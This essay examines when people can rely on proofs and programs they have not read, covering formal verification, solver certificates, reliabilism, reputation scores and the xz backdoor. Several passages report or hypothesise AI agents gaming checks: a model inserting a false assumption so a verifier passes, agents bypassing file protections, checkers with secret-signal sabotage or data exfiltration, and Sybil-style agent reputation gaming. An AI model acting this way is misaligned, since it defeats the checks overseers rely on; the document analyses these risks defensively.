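The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees, while most journals use one to three. They held seminars on it for years and finally reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. According to Cambridge University Press, they had found no errors in the many parts they checked, but had no time or energy to check everything. The journal published the full proof almost eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales admits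 that he started the formal proof out of frustration, as a way to bypass the referees.

The formal statement fits in a few lines. Take balls of radius 1, and let V be the set of their centres. For every such V there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

of the centres. Dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18, which is about 0.74, plus an error that shrinks to nothing as the sphere grows. The team avoided any mention of volume so that the statement would depend on as few definitions as possible.

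Thomas Hales and his collaborators finished their formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2014, after about 20 work-years and half a million lines of proof scripts. It covered the original proof's 300 pages of text and three sets of computer calculations. The slowest part, checking nearly a thousand inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours, and a second run at Radboud University gave identical results. At least three groups have repeated every part of the check.

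The team corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant error in the original argument. They also found a bug in the program that listed the networks. The bug had done no harm in 1998, but it made an early draft of the new proof miss two networks. The referees were right about the theorem, but these corrections show how much careful readers can miss. Hales and colleagues call a HOL Light proof "more reliable by orders of magnitude" than ordinary peer review. This is plausible, but they offer no measurement of it.

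The team concedes that it rewrote the proof before formalising it, so it does not claim that the 1998 text or programs are free of errors. It also concedes that it produced the list of networks in another proof assistant, Isabelle. Hales translated the conclusion by hand into an assumption in HOL Light, and he calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

For decades the best reason not to write formal proofs was the labour, and AI systems have removed most of it. In *autoformalisation*, an AI system translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that in March 2026 the company Math Inc. autoformalised the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions, about a week after announcing the eight-dimensional case. The proof was about 500,000 lines long, as much as the Kepler team had written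 in 20 work-years. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in September, was 13 million lines long and took 11 days.

### Programs that arrive with proofs

Proof checking can also let a computer run software from strangers. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) considered applications that run their own code inside the core of an operating system for speed, where a mistake can crash the machine or expose other people's data. Their solution was *proof-carrying code*. The operating system publishes a safety policy, which sets out what outside code may do, and the programmer sends her code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system works out from the code what must be true for it to be safe, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that.

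In one example, a program receives the address of a table entry that holds a tag and a piece of data. It may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The operating system works backwards through the program and adds a condition for every instruction that reads or writes memory. For an instruction that changes the data, the condition is that the program has permission to write there. This condition can be proved for a program that tests the tag first, but no valid proof can exist for one that writes without testing it.

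The operating system does not need a record of who wrote the code or whether anyone altered it on the way. An alteration will usually change the conditions the proof must establish, so the proof will no longer fit. Tampering can go unnoticed only when the altered code still obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, which are small programs that pick out messages from network traffic. Checking a proof took one to three milliseconds. After that, the filter needed no further supervision and ran faster than filters protected by other safety methods. A filter that threw away every message could also have passed, because the policy covered only safety. Necula and Lee named the difficulty of producing proofs automatically as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use, but it is much less of an obstacle now that AI systems can write proofs.

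A related method lets people use a large program's answer without trusting the program. A *solver* searches for a way to satisfy a list of conditions. If it finds one, anyone can test it. Security engineers often want the solver to find none, because that can mean no attack will work. When the solver reports that there is none, people have nothing to test, so it has to supply a certificate, which is a proof that no solution exists.

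Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Suppose x and y can each be true or false, and a solver reports that no choice satisfies all four of these conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two more lines. Line 5 is "x", with a note to use lines 1 and 2. The checker sets x to false. Line 1 then requires y to be true, which makes line 2 false, so x must be true. Line 6 is a contradiction, with a note to use lines 5, 3 and 4. Since x is true, line 3 requires y to be true, which makes line 4 false. The checker never searches, so it can be a small program even when the solver is huge. Some of the certificates in Philipp's tests were 4.6 gigabytes long.

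### Verified compilers and operating systems

CompCert is a C compiler written mostly in Coq. Its developers proved that when it translates a program successfully, the translation behaves as the original should, provided the original does nothing that C leaves undefined. Ordinary compilers have no such proof, and their mistakes are hard to find because programmers tend to blame their own code.

In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had a bug. Over three years they reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two most widely used free compilers.

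They found bugs in CompCert too. Six made it produce wrong translations without warning, but all six were in an early stage that the proof did not cover. Another problem produced instructions with numbers too large for the processor, which a later tool rejected. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof over more of the early stage. The researchers spent about six years of processor time testing the new version and found no wrong translations, though they found some in every other compiler they tested. The middle stages, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster, had bugs in every compiler except CompCert.

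The difference later shrank. One of the same researchers ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and GCC, and found no mistakes in CompCert and only one in GCC. Another million, with different settings, revealed no mistakes in CompCert, GCC or LLVM's C compiler. So testing and repair had brought ordinary compilers close to CompCert, at least on the sort of program Csmith generates, though CompCert's proof also covers programs that Csmith would never generate.

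Most of the bugs found in CompCert since then were in its last stage, which prints instructions for the processor and has no proof. In one case it printed the inputs to a rarely used instruction in the wrong order. Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs in the verified parts. They complain that experts have concentrated on theoretical weaknesses, such as the tool that turns Coq code into a runnable program, although no known bug came from there. Ordinary testing of the printing stage would have helped more.

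The other standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof in Isabelle that its roughly 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of hand-written machine-level code worked correctly. Later work extended the guarantee to the compiled program on one kind of processor, so users of that processor no longer had to trust the compiler.

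### Bugs around verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for what such proofs miss. A distributed system runs on several computers, which must stay consistent even when messages are lost or a computer crashes. The researchers read the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and ran it while deliberately duplicating, reordering and losing messages.

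They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's developers, for instance, had assumed that a request would always arrive in one piece, so a partial request could crash the server. A client could also hide extra commands inside a request. Two bugs were in specifications, and three were in the tools that ran the verification. The worst of these three was in IronFleet's build tool. If the program that searched for proofs crashed, the build tool reported that whatever it was checking had passed.

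Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the complicated rules by which the machines coordinate. Over a single year, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in four widely used systems without proofs. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger, do more and have far more users. Three research prototypes are also a small sample. But the locations of the 16 bugs they did find fit the CompCert results. All were where verified code met something else, in components that typically had only a few hundred lines. The researchers built a testing kit for those components that could detect 13 of the 16.

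### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published *Program Verification: The Very Idea* in the journal that had printed the attack by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. He argued that a proof can show how a program behaves on an abstract machine, because people define such a machine by its rules. But people can learn only from experience whether a physical computer follows the same rules, because that is a question of cause and effect. He concluded that proof alone can never guarantee what a running program will do. Many computer scientists were furious, and ten signed a letter protesting the paper's publication.

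Fetzer's main point is correct, and CompCert illustrates it. A version of CompCert for the KVX processor uses an instruction that reads memory without stopping the program if the address is invalid. The developers modeled the instruction as returning zero for an invalid address. But the real processor's test of validity is looser than the model's, so it could return whatever was stored there. The proofs were still accepted, and Monniaux and Boulmé point out that a compiler relying on the wrong model could have produced faulty code.

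The logician Jon Barwise replied in 1989 that all applied mathematics has this limitation. An engineer's calculations describe an idealised bridge, but they are still useful. Fetzer's argument counts against claims of certainty, but people can have good grounds for relying on a program without being certain that it will work.

A proof also lets people ask whether the processor carries out its instructions as the manual describes, instead of whether a particular program will misbehave on any of its possible inputs. Millions of other programs test the processor in this way every day. The model of the processor used in the proof can leave out a great deal. Necula and Lee's had no timing, caches or interrupts, because none of these affected the kind of safety they wanted to prove.

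The objection matters less for mathematics, since a theorem is not about any machine. But a kernel does run on a machine, and a hardware fault could in principle make it accept a bad proof. Repeating the check on different computers, as the Kepler team did, makes that very unlikely.

### Trusting neither the agents nor the solvers

Philipp, who works for the German company secunet, takes this approach further than anyone had before. He starts from a weakness in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Verus translates each program into a series of questions for a solver called z3, and accepts the program if z3 reports for each one that no counterexample exists. Its users therefore have to trust both the translation and z3, in which researchers have found dozens of serious bugs. An AI agent that earns a reward whenever Verus accepts its code has a strong incentive to exploit such bugs. In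 an earlier project, a model learned to pass by inserting a line that made the verifier assume something false.

Philipp decided what to build and reviewed the specifications for a new system. His agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and no person reviewed either. The agents modified z3 to produce certificates and wrote programs to check them. Most kinds of certificate have two checkers: one developed and proved sound in Isabelle, and a much faster one written in Rust and verified with Verus.

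The argument was still circular, because Verus had relied on z3 to verify the Rust checkers. Philipp therefore had the system certify every answer z3 gave in the process and compare the last step of Verus's translation with a definition in Isabelle. All 3,726 questions from 20 Rust packages passed, and the checks took about as long as the original verification. Three of the packages were the checkers themselves, and the other 17 were Philipp's or the agents' own examples, so he does not claim that the method would cover other people's code.

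By Philipp's account, users of a certified result no longer have to trust z3 or the other solvers, the last step of the translation, or anything the agents reported about their own work. They still have to trust:

- the specifications;
- Isabelle's kernel, the tool that turns its definitions into runnable code, and the compilers;
- the earlier steps of Verus's translation;
- the programs that read the input and print the verdict;
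- the tools that prevent agents from changing a specification after its review.

He leaves attacks on the hardware and the operating system out of account.

People have to review about 5,000 lines of specifications, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. But the trusted base also includes up to 10,000 lines of input, output and enforcement code that the agents wrote and no person has read. People have to rely on tests for this code, whereas this view usually relies on a kernel that people can trust because it is small enough to inspect. The agents tested most of the input code by comparing two separate implementations. One input program has no second implementation, and the agents' original tests missed 15 of 18 errors a reviewer planted in it. Three of the missed errors could have made the system accept a false result. New tests catch all 18.

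Philipp also attacked the system. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but he found six gaps in the tools around them. In one attack, a change to the unverified code that prints the verdict made a checker report a rejected proof as verified whenever someone set a hidden switch. The altered program still passed verification and all its tests. Fonseca and colleagues had found a similar weakness in IronFleet's build tool nine years earlier. Philipp's tools now block any change to the files that print verdicts, but an agent might still bypass this protection because the tools run under the same user account as the agents.

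Such tools don't help if the specification is too weak. One checker's specification requires only that the checker never accept a false certificate. An agent could write a checker that rejects good certificates on a secret signal, or copies its input to an outsider, and still prove that it meets the specification. Philipp concludes that only someone reviewing the specification could prevent this.

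## The view that a good track record is enough

Hardly any everyday software comes with a proof. Few programmers could explain how GCC works, and the Utah researchers found 79 bugs in it, but programmers rely on it because it has compiled an enormous number of programs correctly. Some people think a *track record*, or history of successes and failures, could also justify relying on an AI system's unread proofs and programs.

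### Reliabilism

The philosophical case starts from *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone with good eyesight who sees a bus coming is justified in believing it is coming, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. Alvin Goldman set out the theory in a 1979 paper that a number of philosophers came to regard as a turning point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) still counts it among the leading theories of justification but grants that it has well-known problems.

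The process may sometimes go wrong, but it must tend to produce true beliefs, and one success doesn't establish a tendency. Goldman compared two espresso machines. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today and you still have it tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. If a bad machine makes a good cup by luck, you have much less reason to expect another.

In this theory, the machine's reliability justifies the belief, and the cups it has already made are only evidence of that reliability. This evidence can mislead, because a machine may have made 300 good cups from a bag of beans that has just run out.

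### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied Goldman's theory to computer simulations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had pointed out that a large simulation takes far more steps than anyone could go through, so a researcher cannot justify its results by checking how the computer reached them. He called such processes epistemically opaque. Durán and Formanek replied that the researcher can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They called this view *computational reliabilism*.

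Durán and Formanek also made the theory more demanding than Goldman's version, which does not require people to know that the process they rely on is reliable. They do not require a researcher to follow the simulation, but if she claims that a method for testing it is reliable, she must be able to give reasons. Someone may then ask for reasons to trust those reasons, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* makes a similar demand of everyone with a stake in a computer system, including the public. They can't simply assume that the results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

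Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable, and a track record is only one of them. Researchers can compare the program with the mathematics it is supposed to carry out, and its results with measurements. They can build several quite different models and check whether the results agree. In one study, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when infections would peak, although one predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would be affected. Researchers can also look at how a simulation's techniques have performed before. Finally, they can ask experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak evidence by itself. They often give most weight to the comparisons with mathematics and measurements, and they warn that a method with a history of success in one field may fail in another.

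So even the best-known defence of relying on opaque computer processes does not hold that a good record is enough. Later work extends the theory without changing this. *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies it to algorithms in general and also counts the expertise and research culture of the people who build them as evidence. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies it to AI systems, such as one that looks for fractures in medical images. The reliability of such a system gives a doctor "defeasible reasons" to act on its output, meaning reasons that new evidence can overturn.

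### Serious errors that hardly change the average

Suppose the police use a program that matches faces to suspects, and it has almost always been right. Then it picks out an innocent person. One mistake among thousands barely changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys argued that an error this serious can be reason enough to stop considering the program reliable.

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, thinks this is a real problem for the theory and illustrates it with the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket. The rocket's guidance software included parts that had worked on every flight of the earlier Ariane 4, so judged by its record, the software was reliable. But Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity soon exceeded the largest number that one part of the software could store. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about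 37 seconds after launch.

Durán's reply depends on what caused the error. A random fault, such as a stray miscalculation, needn't change anyone's opinion of a program. To check whether a fault is random, people can rerun the program under the same conditions and see whether the error recurs. Sometimes the conditions have changed, as when a face-recognition program is used on people in surgical masks. People should then suspend judgement until the masks come off or somebody adapts the program.

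In other cases people relied on the wrong evidence. Two researchers claimed that their program could distinguish criminals from other people by their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. The figure came almost entirely from matching facial features between two sets of photographs, and no theory of crime supported it. Durán holds that people must give up such a measure once a better one is available.

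The hardest cases involve evidence that nobody thought to collect. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. In such cases Durán relies on doctors and researchers to question the system's outputs, which he describes as a partial return to an epistemology centred on people. His defence of the track record therefore depends on community scrutiny for errors that no one has foreseen.

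These rules mostly cover what to believe after a serious error. They would have been little help with the first Ariane 5, because nobody could launch it again to see whether the fault was random.

Humphreys's conclusion is too strong, though, because how often a program fails is a separate question from how often people should let it fail before they stop using it, which depends on how much harm a failure does. A single wrongful arrest may show that the police were using the program for something that needed a much lower error rate, even if the program is exactly as accurate as they thought.

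Some single errors deserve more weight than a simple count would give them, because they reveal how a program works. Researchers found that an image classifier had been telling wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. Its earlier successes are therefore poor evidence of how it will do with a husky in the snow.

### Turning a history into a score

A *reputation system* collects reports of how people or programs have behaved and combines them into a score. An online marketplace, for example, may show what percentage of a seller's customers were satisfied. A plain percentage absurdly ranks a seller with one happy customer out of one above a seller with 990 out of 1,000. One common correction starts with an assumption about contributors with no history.

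Suppose that a programmer's contributions are each good with the same unknown probability p, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. Before seeing any of her work, treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. A programmer with probability p produces n good contributions in a row with probability pⁿ, so after n successes each value of p deserves a weight proportional to pⁿ. The weighted average of p is

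∫pⁿ⁺¹dp ÷ ∫pⁿdp = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If some contributions failed, and s of the n were good, the same method gives (s + 1)/(n + 2). The seller with one happy customer now scores 67 per cent, and the seller with 990 out of 1,000 scores 98.9 per cent.

After 300 good contributions and no failures, the programmer scores 301/302, so the expected failure rate is about 0.33 per cent. The true rate could be higher. With a failure rate of f, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when f is about 1 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the record therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1 per cent. For long records with no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of contributions.

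| Contributions, all good | Expected failure rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.0033% | 0.010% |

These limits may be good enough for work that someone can easily correct, but they are much less reassuring when a failure is very expensive. If one bad contribution would cost a bank $10 million, a failure rate of 1 per cent means an average loss of $100,000 for every contribution it accepts. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the bank would need about three million contributions without a failure. Under the same assumptions that gave the near-perfect score of 301/302, the chance that the next 300 contributions will all be good is only 301/601, or about half.

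The calculation also assumes that the programmer does not choose when to fail. Suppose that one new contributor in a thousand is an attacker who does careful work until he has the chance to do serious damage, and that his first 300 contributions are all good. If the others are honest and each makes mistakes in 1 per cent of contributions, each has about a 5 per cent chance of matching that record. About one in fifty contributors with this record is therefore an attacker. Honest people vary, and real attackers make mistakes too, so a spotless record is not a reason for suspicion. But a longer record cannot distinguish an honest contributor from an attacker who is willing to wait.

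### What a famous name adds to an argument

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, tested whether an author's name affects how mathematicians judge an argument. In their first experiment, 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates read three short arguments online and rated how persuasive each was, from 0 to 100. The three were an informal argument by Timothy Gowers about the digits of π, a picture that J. E. Littlewood had used to justify a theorem, and a formal proof from a textbook. For each argument, a random half of the readers learned its source.

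Readers who saw Gowers's name rated his argument about 8 points higher on average. Littlewood's name added 17 points among the researchers but had no significant effect on the students, many of whom commented that a picture is not a proof. Naming the textbook made no significant difference to the formal proof's rating, which was around 80 either way.

To test whether the textbook was just less impressive than Gowers or Littlewood, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos ran a second experiment with 71 mathematicians in the United States. They replaced the textbook proof with a harder one by the famous mathematician George Pólya, but his name made no difference either. In a third experiment, they told 214 mathematicians to consider only the information in the argument, and the names of Gowers and Littlewood still raised the ratings.

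Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that an author's reputation matters only when readers still have doubts after reading the argument. Reputation could therefore matter a great deal for a proof that nobody has read, since all the doubt remains. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because every participant had a short argument to read. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos leave open whether an author's name would count for more with an extremely complex proof. They mention one mathematician who said that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture must be right, partly because Perelman's earlier work had been reliable. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) also argue that some mathematicians become highly confident of a result on someone else's authority, and that reading a proof does not always fully convince them.

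All this concerns what persuades mathematicians. It doesn't show how often a well-known author's arguments are correct, which anyone would need to know before relying on the author's reputation.

### Errors in the work of trusted authors

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors in a 2014 article for the newsletter of the Institute for Advanced Study. One was in a paper that several groups of mathematicians had studied in seminars and used in their work since 1993. He discovered it only when he gave a series of lectures on the subject in 1999–2000, and Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The proof of a key lemma was wrong, and the lemma could not be saved as he had stated it. A weaker lemma was enough for everything that depended on the original.

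He attributed the delay to the way mathematicians check proofs. A technical argument by a trusted author, he wrote, "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. The episode scared him, and around 2000 he began to look for a proof assistant that could check his work.

The other error lasted longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument that a 1989 result by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov could not be true. Simpson did not identify a mistake in their paper, so it was unclear which side was wrong. Voevodsky remained sure of the result until 2013. Other researchers avoided using it but did not challenge the two authors, and Voevodsky thought the pair's strong reputations were part of the reason.

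Both errors show that reputation systems often count contributions in which nobody has noticed anything wrong, when they should count those that somebody has checked and found to be good. If people notice only one failure in ten, the true failure rate after 300 contributions with no noticed failures could still be as high as about 10 per cent. People also check an author's work less once the author has a good record, so they are less likely to notice the next error.

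### The xz backdoor

xz is a free library for compressing data, and many versions of the Linux operating system include it. For years it had a single core maintainer, Lasse Collin, who later acknowledged that he could not keep up with the work. An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a "diligent, effective contributor", according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). The security company Checkmarx describes how accounts that nobody recognised pressed Collin to accept Tan's work and add a maintainer. Tan eventually became co-maintainer and, as The Intercept (2024) reported, could then add code without anyone else's approval.

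Tan used this access to hide a backdoor in two versions of the library. On some widely used kinds of Linux, a program for logging in to a computer remotely also loads xz, and the backdoor could receive secret commands from the attacker there. The bad versions came out in February 2024. About a month later Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident, according to the security news site Duo.

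Tan's earlier contributions were useful, so a score based on them would have been high and would have described that work accurately. The mistake was to treat the score as a reason to stop reviewing Tan's changes. Most people who help maintain free software for years are honest, and no project can examine everything they do with equal care. But a project can check minor changes less closely when a contributor has a good record, while still requiring a second person to approve anything that could give an attacker control of other people's computers.

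### Whether a new model inherits the old one's record

A track record belongs to a process, and it is hard to decide which one. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that a reliabilist has to say clearly which process produced a belief. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes that she is looking at a computer. Her belief comes from vision, but also from vision in favourable conditions, and from vision in favourable conditions at that place and time. These processes may not be equally reliable, and the narrowest may have happened only once.

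An AI system's proof raises the same problem. The relevant process might be the company's models in general, this version of one model, or this version working on number theory with certain tools and a mathematician guiding it. A broad description gives a long record that may have little to do with the proof in question, while a narrow one gives a highly relevant record that is too short to be much use. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) finds a similar difficulty in medicine. The result of comparing doctors with a diagnostic system can depend on the level at which people measure reliability, so computational reliabilism does not yet settle which to believe when the doctors and the system disagree.

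Goldman's espresso drinker could expect another good cup because she still had the same machine, but someone who switches to a new version of a model is using a different one. The developer may have changed the training data, the training method and the tools, and the new version may fail at something the old one did well, even if it does better on average. Even unchanged code with a good record can fail when its surroundings change, as the Ariane 5 software did.

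A user could give the old version's successes less weight. For example, she might treat 10,000 successes by the previous version as if they were 100 by the new one, which would leave a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. But she can't work out the right weight from the formula. She would do better to run the new version on a large sample of old tasks with known answers. The results would give the new version its own track record, provided its developer did not train it on those tasks.

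### Cheap identities

Reputation also depends on people keeping their names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, models strangers who meet repeatedly, can either cooperate or cheat, and can freely come back under a new name. A cheat can escape a bad reputation by starting again. The community can discourage this by treating all newcomers badly until they have earned some trust, but then honest newcomers suffer too. Friedman and Resnick considered charging people to enter, or having a trusted body issue each person a single name that she can't replace.

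With a uniform prior, a contributor with no history scores 1/2. Anyone whose score falls below that will do better with a new account, so low scores disappear. Giving newcomers a lower starting score reduces what bad contributors gain by starting again, but good newcomers then take longer to find work.

AI agents make the problem worse, because one operator can run thousands of them under different names, drop the ones that fail and keep the lucky ones. If 1,000 agents each fail half the time, about one of them will complete its first ten tasks without a failure, and anyone who sees only that agent's record will badly overestimate its reliability. The operator can also have the agents recommend one another, much as unknown accounts pressed for a new maintainer at xz. Attaching the record to the operator or the model would help, if there were a reliable way to tell which model did the work.

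### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

A system builds a track record fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as proofs in Lean or programs with thorough tests. But a user who can check each result has little need for that record. It matters most when checking is difficult, for example when she wants to know whether a formal statement captures the theorem she had in mind, or whether a program will be easy to maintain.

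Success on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Karnatak and colleagues point out that generative AI systems can do very well on some tasks and fail unexpectedly on similar ones, and that a source may be reliable on average without being able to identify the cases where it is not. A system can also learn to satisfy the check without doing the job, like the model in Philipp's earlier project that made its verifier assume something false. An excellent record on checked tasks would then show only that the system could pass the checks.

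Success on tasks that are easy to check may still have some connection to success on tasks that are hard to check. A system that can prove hard theorems in Lean must be able to construct long arguments without a wrong step, and this probably helps when it writes a proof in ordinary prose. People can measure how much it helps by paying experts to examine thoroughly the results of a random sample of tasks that are hard to check. If the experts found no failures in 300, the limit of 1 per cent would apply to those tasks, as long as the experts rarely missed a failure and the system could not tell which results they would examine.

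Marchal and colleagues want AI agents to show competence, falsifiability and good epistemic conduct before people trust them. The proposal seems a sensible response to the limits of a track record, but people would still need ways to test whether an agent met these requirements.

### Reputation scores for AI agents

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a reputation system for markets in which AI agents compete for programming work. After each task, the system records the kind of task, whether the agent succeeded, how the result was checked and how strong that check was. An expert's attempt to break a program, for example, counts for more than an automated test. Each agent has a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work, and the system uses these cards to decide which agent gets a job, how much access it has and how carefully its work must be checked. Agents must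 also put up money they can lose if they perform badly.

Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, according to automated tests. Another has done only 50 debugging tasks, but also 30 security audits, with an 85 per cent success rate according to expert reviewers. A customer needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. An ordinary score would probably favour the first agent because its record is longer. The proposed system leaves out the debugging tasks and chooses the second agent.

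That is a better choice, but little evidence remains once the system has set aside the irrelevant tasks. Suppose the second agent succeeded in 26 of its 30 audits. An agent with a true success rate of only 72 per cent would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so a customer with $10 million at stake would still want someone to check the audit.

The system's separate cards address the problem of applying a record from one kind of task to another, and its ratings of checks are meant to distinguish a good result from one that merely passed. Chishti and colleagues describe a design but report no experiment, and nobody has yet shown that it works. They leave open how to measure the strength of a check, how to treat new agents, and how to stop agents from learning to pass familiar tests or colluding with the people or programs that check them. The cards would also fail to expose a patient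 attacker such as Tan, who would have had an excellent card for maintaining compression software.

### Tests where nobody knows the right answer

Success rates are no use when nobody can say what counts as success. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) offer a test for such cases. They check whether a recommendation from a large language model, an AI system that writes text, stays the same when the question changes in various ways.

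Suppose a company asks a model which of two databases to buy, and the model recommends the first. The test has four stages:

1. Ask the same question several times.
2. Change the wording or the order of the options, without changing the decision.
3. Add reasonable details, such as the size of the company.
4. Move to a broader or related situation, such as companies in another industry.

If the model changes its recommendation at stage 1 or 2, the recommendation has "no warrant". If it first changes at stage 3, the warrant is "conditional", because the recommendation depends on details the company left out. A recommendation that changes only at stage 4 has "basic" warrant, and one that doesn't change at any stage has "strong" warrant. Vardi and Sedoc call the result a reliance certificate.

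Vardi and Sedoc have tested their proposal, unlike Chishti and colleagues. They used 100 questions on 22 topics and another 40 that experts had already sorted by how much warrant a recommendation should have. Another AI system wrote the altered questions, and human raters agreed with the intended type of change in 23 of 24 cases. On the 40 sorted questions, average certificates rose or stayed level as the experts' categories rose for all six models, and the upward trend was statistically significant for five. In another comparison, all seven models' recommendations had stronger certificates on questions where people agreed more with one another, and this result was significant for six.

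These results show that the certificate measures more than how confident a model sounds. They cannot show that recommendations with strong certificates are usually right, because Vardi and Sedoc designed the test for questions without known answers. People can agree and be wrong, and a model with a consistent bias will give the same bad advice at every stage. Durán's test for random faults has the same limit, since an error that recurs on every run is systematic. A model that has learned a false lemma from a respected paper may repeat it however the question is phrased, and would then receive a strong certificate for it.

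## The view that someone must answer for the artifact

Some people hold that nobody should rely on a proof or program unless an identifiable person has vouched for it and will have to answer for it if it turns out to be bad. An AI system that gives the same bad advice every time loses nothing when a company follows that advice and buys the wrong database, and they think this matters more than the system's record. Part of their case is practical, since people who expect blame tend to take care. Some philosophers also argue that taking responsibility for a claim itself gives other people a reason to believe it.

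### Giving one's word

The philosopher J. L. Austin compared saying "I know" with making a promise. Other people may act on either, and someone who says it lightly can be responsible for the trouble that follows. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, defends the comparison with an example. A man looks as if he needs to know the time, so a woman tells him it is noon. He slights her if he treats her words as no reason to believe it. He would not slight her if he had merely overheard her telling someone else, or if he doubted only her watch because he had seen her bang it against a lamp-post.

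Hinchman explains this by treating telling as an invitation to trust. On his definition, a speaker sincerely tells a hearer that p if and only if the hearer recognises that she, in asserting p, intends him to become entitled to believe p through this very recognition. The entitlement comes from his understanding of what she is doing, so he needs no evidence that she is usually right, though other information, such as the news about the watch, can defeat it. She takes on an obligation in return. If somebody challenges him, he can ask her for a reason to believe p, and if she has none, he can complain that she misled him.

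Richard Moran argues for a similar view in *Getting Told and Being Believed*. He holds that a speaker gives a reason to believe her statement by openly taking responsibility for its truth, whereas a footprint is evidence whether or not anyone meant to leave it. Philosophers call this the assurance view of testimony (learning something by being told it).

Publishing a theorem fits the assurance view well. Readers who follow the proof hardly need the author's word. On this view, people who don't check the proof are still entitled to use the theorem because a mathematician has told them it is true. If a computer produces a file and nobody vouches for it, they lose that entitlement and need evidence about the file or its source.

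### Whether a machine can make a commitment

Hawley's account of trust supports a similar conclusion, because it makes trust depend on a commitment. A person who says "I have checked every step" can later owe someone an apology or an explanation. An AI system can print the same words, but it is hard to see what it could owe anybody. If it can't make commitments, people can rely on its proofs without being able to trust the system.

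Ryan (2020) reached this conclusion in *In AI We Trust*, which criticises a European Commission expert group for proposing that people should trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan says that people who trust someone have confidence in her, believe she is competent and are vulnerable to what she does. They also expect her to act from goodwill or because she ought to, and may feel betrayed if she fails. The first three conditions can hold for an AI system, but Ryan argues that the last two make no sense. He also worries that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

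*(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) adds that trust is useful because the trusted person can respond to it. For example, a programmer may take more care once she knows that a hospital depends on her code. The article says that narrow AI systems, built for limited tasks, cannot respond in this way. That argument is less convincing now, because a coding agent told that a hospital depends on its program may well write more tests. Ryan's point about responsibility has held up better, since the agent still has nothing to lose if the program fails.

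A company has a lot to lose, and OpenAI has put its name on papers that its models wrote. If Bennett is right that the commitment account also covers groups, a customer could trust a company to answer for a program while only relying on the model that wrote it.

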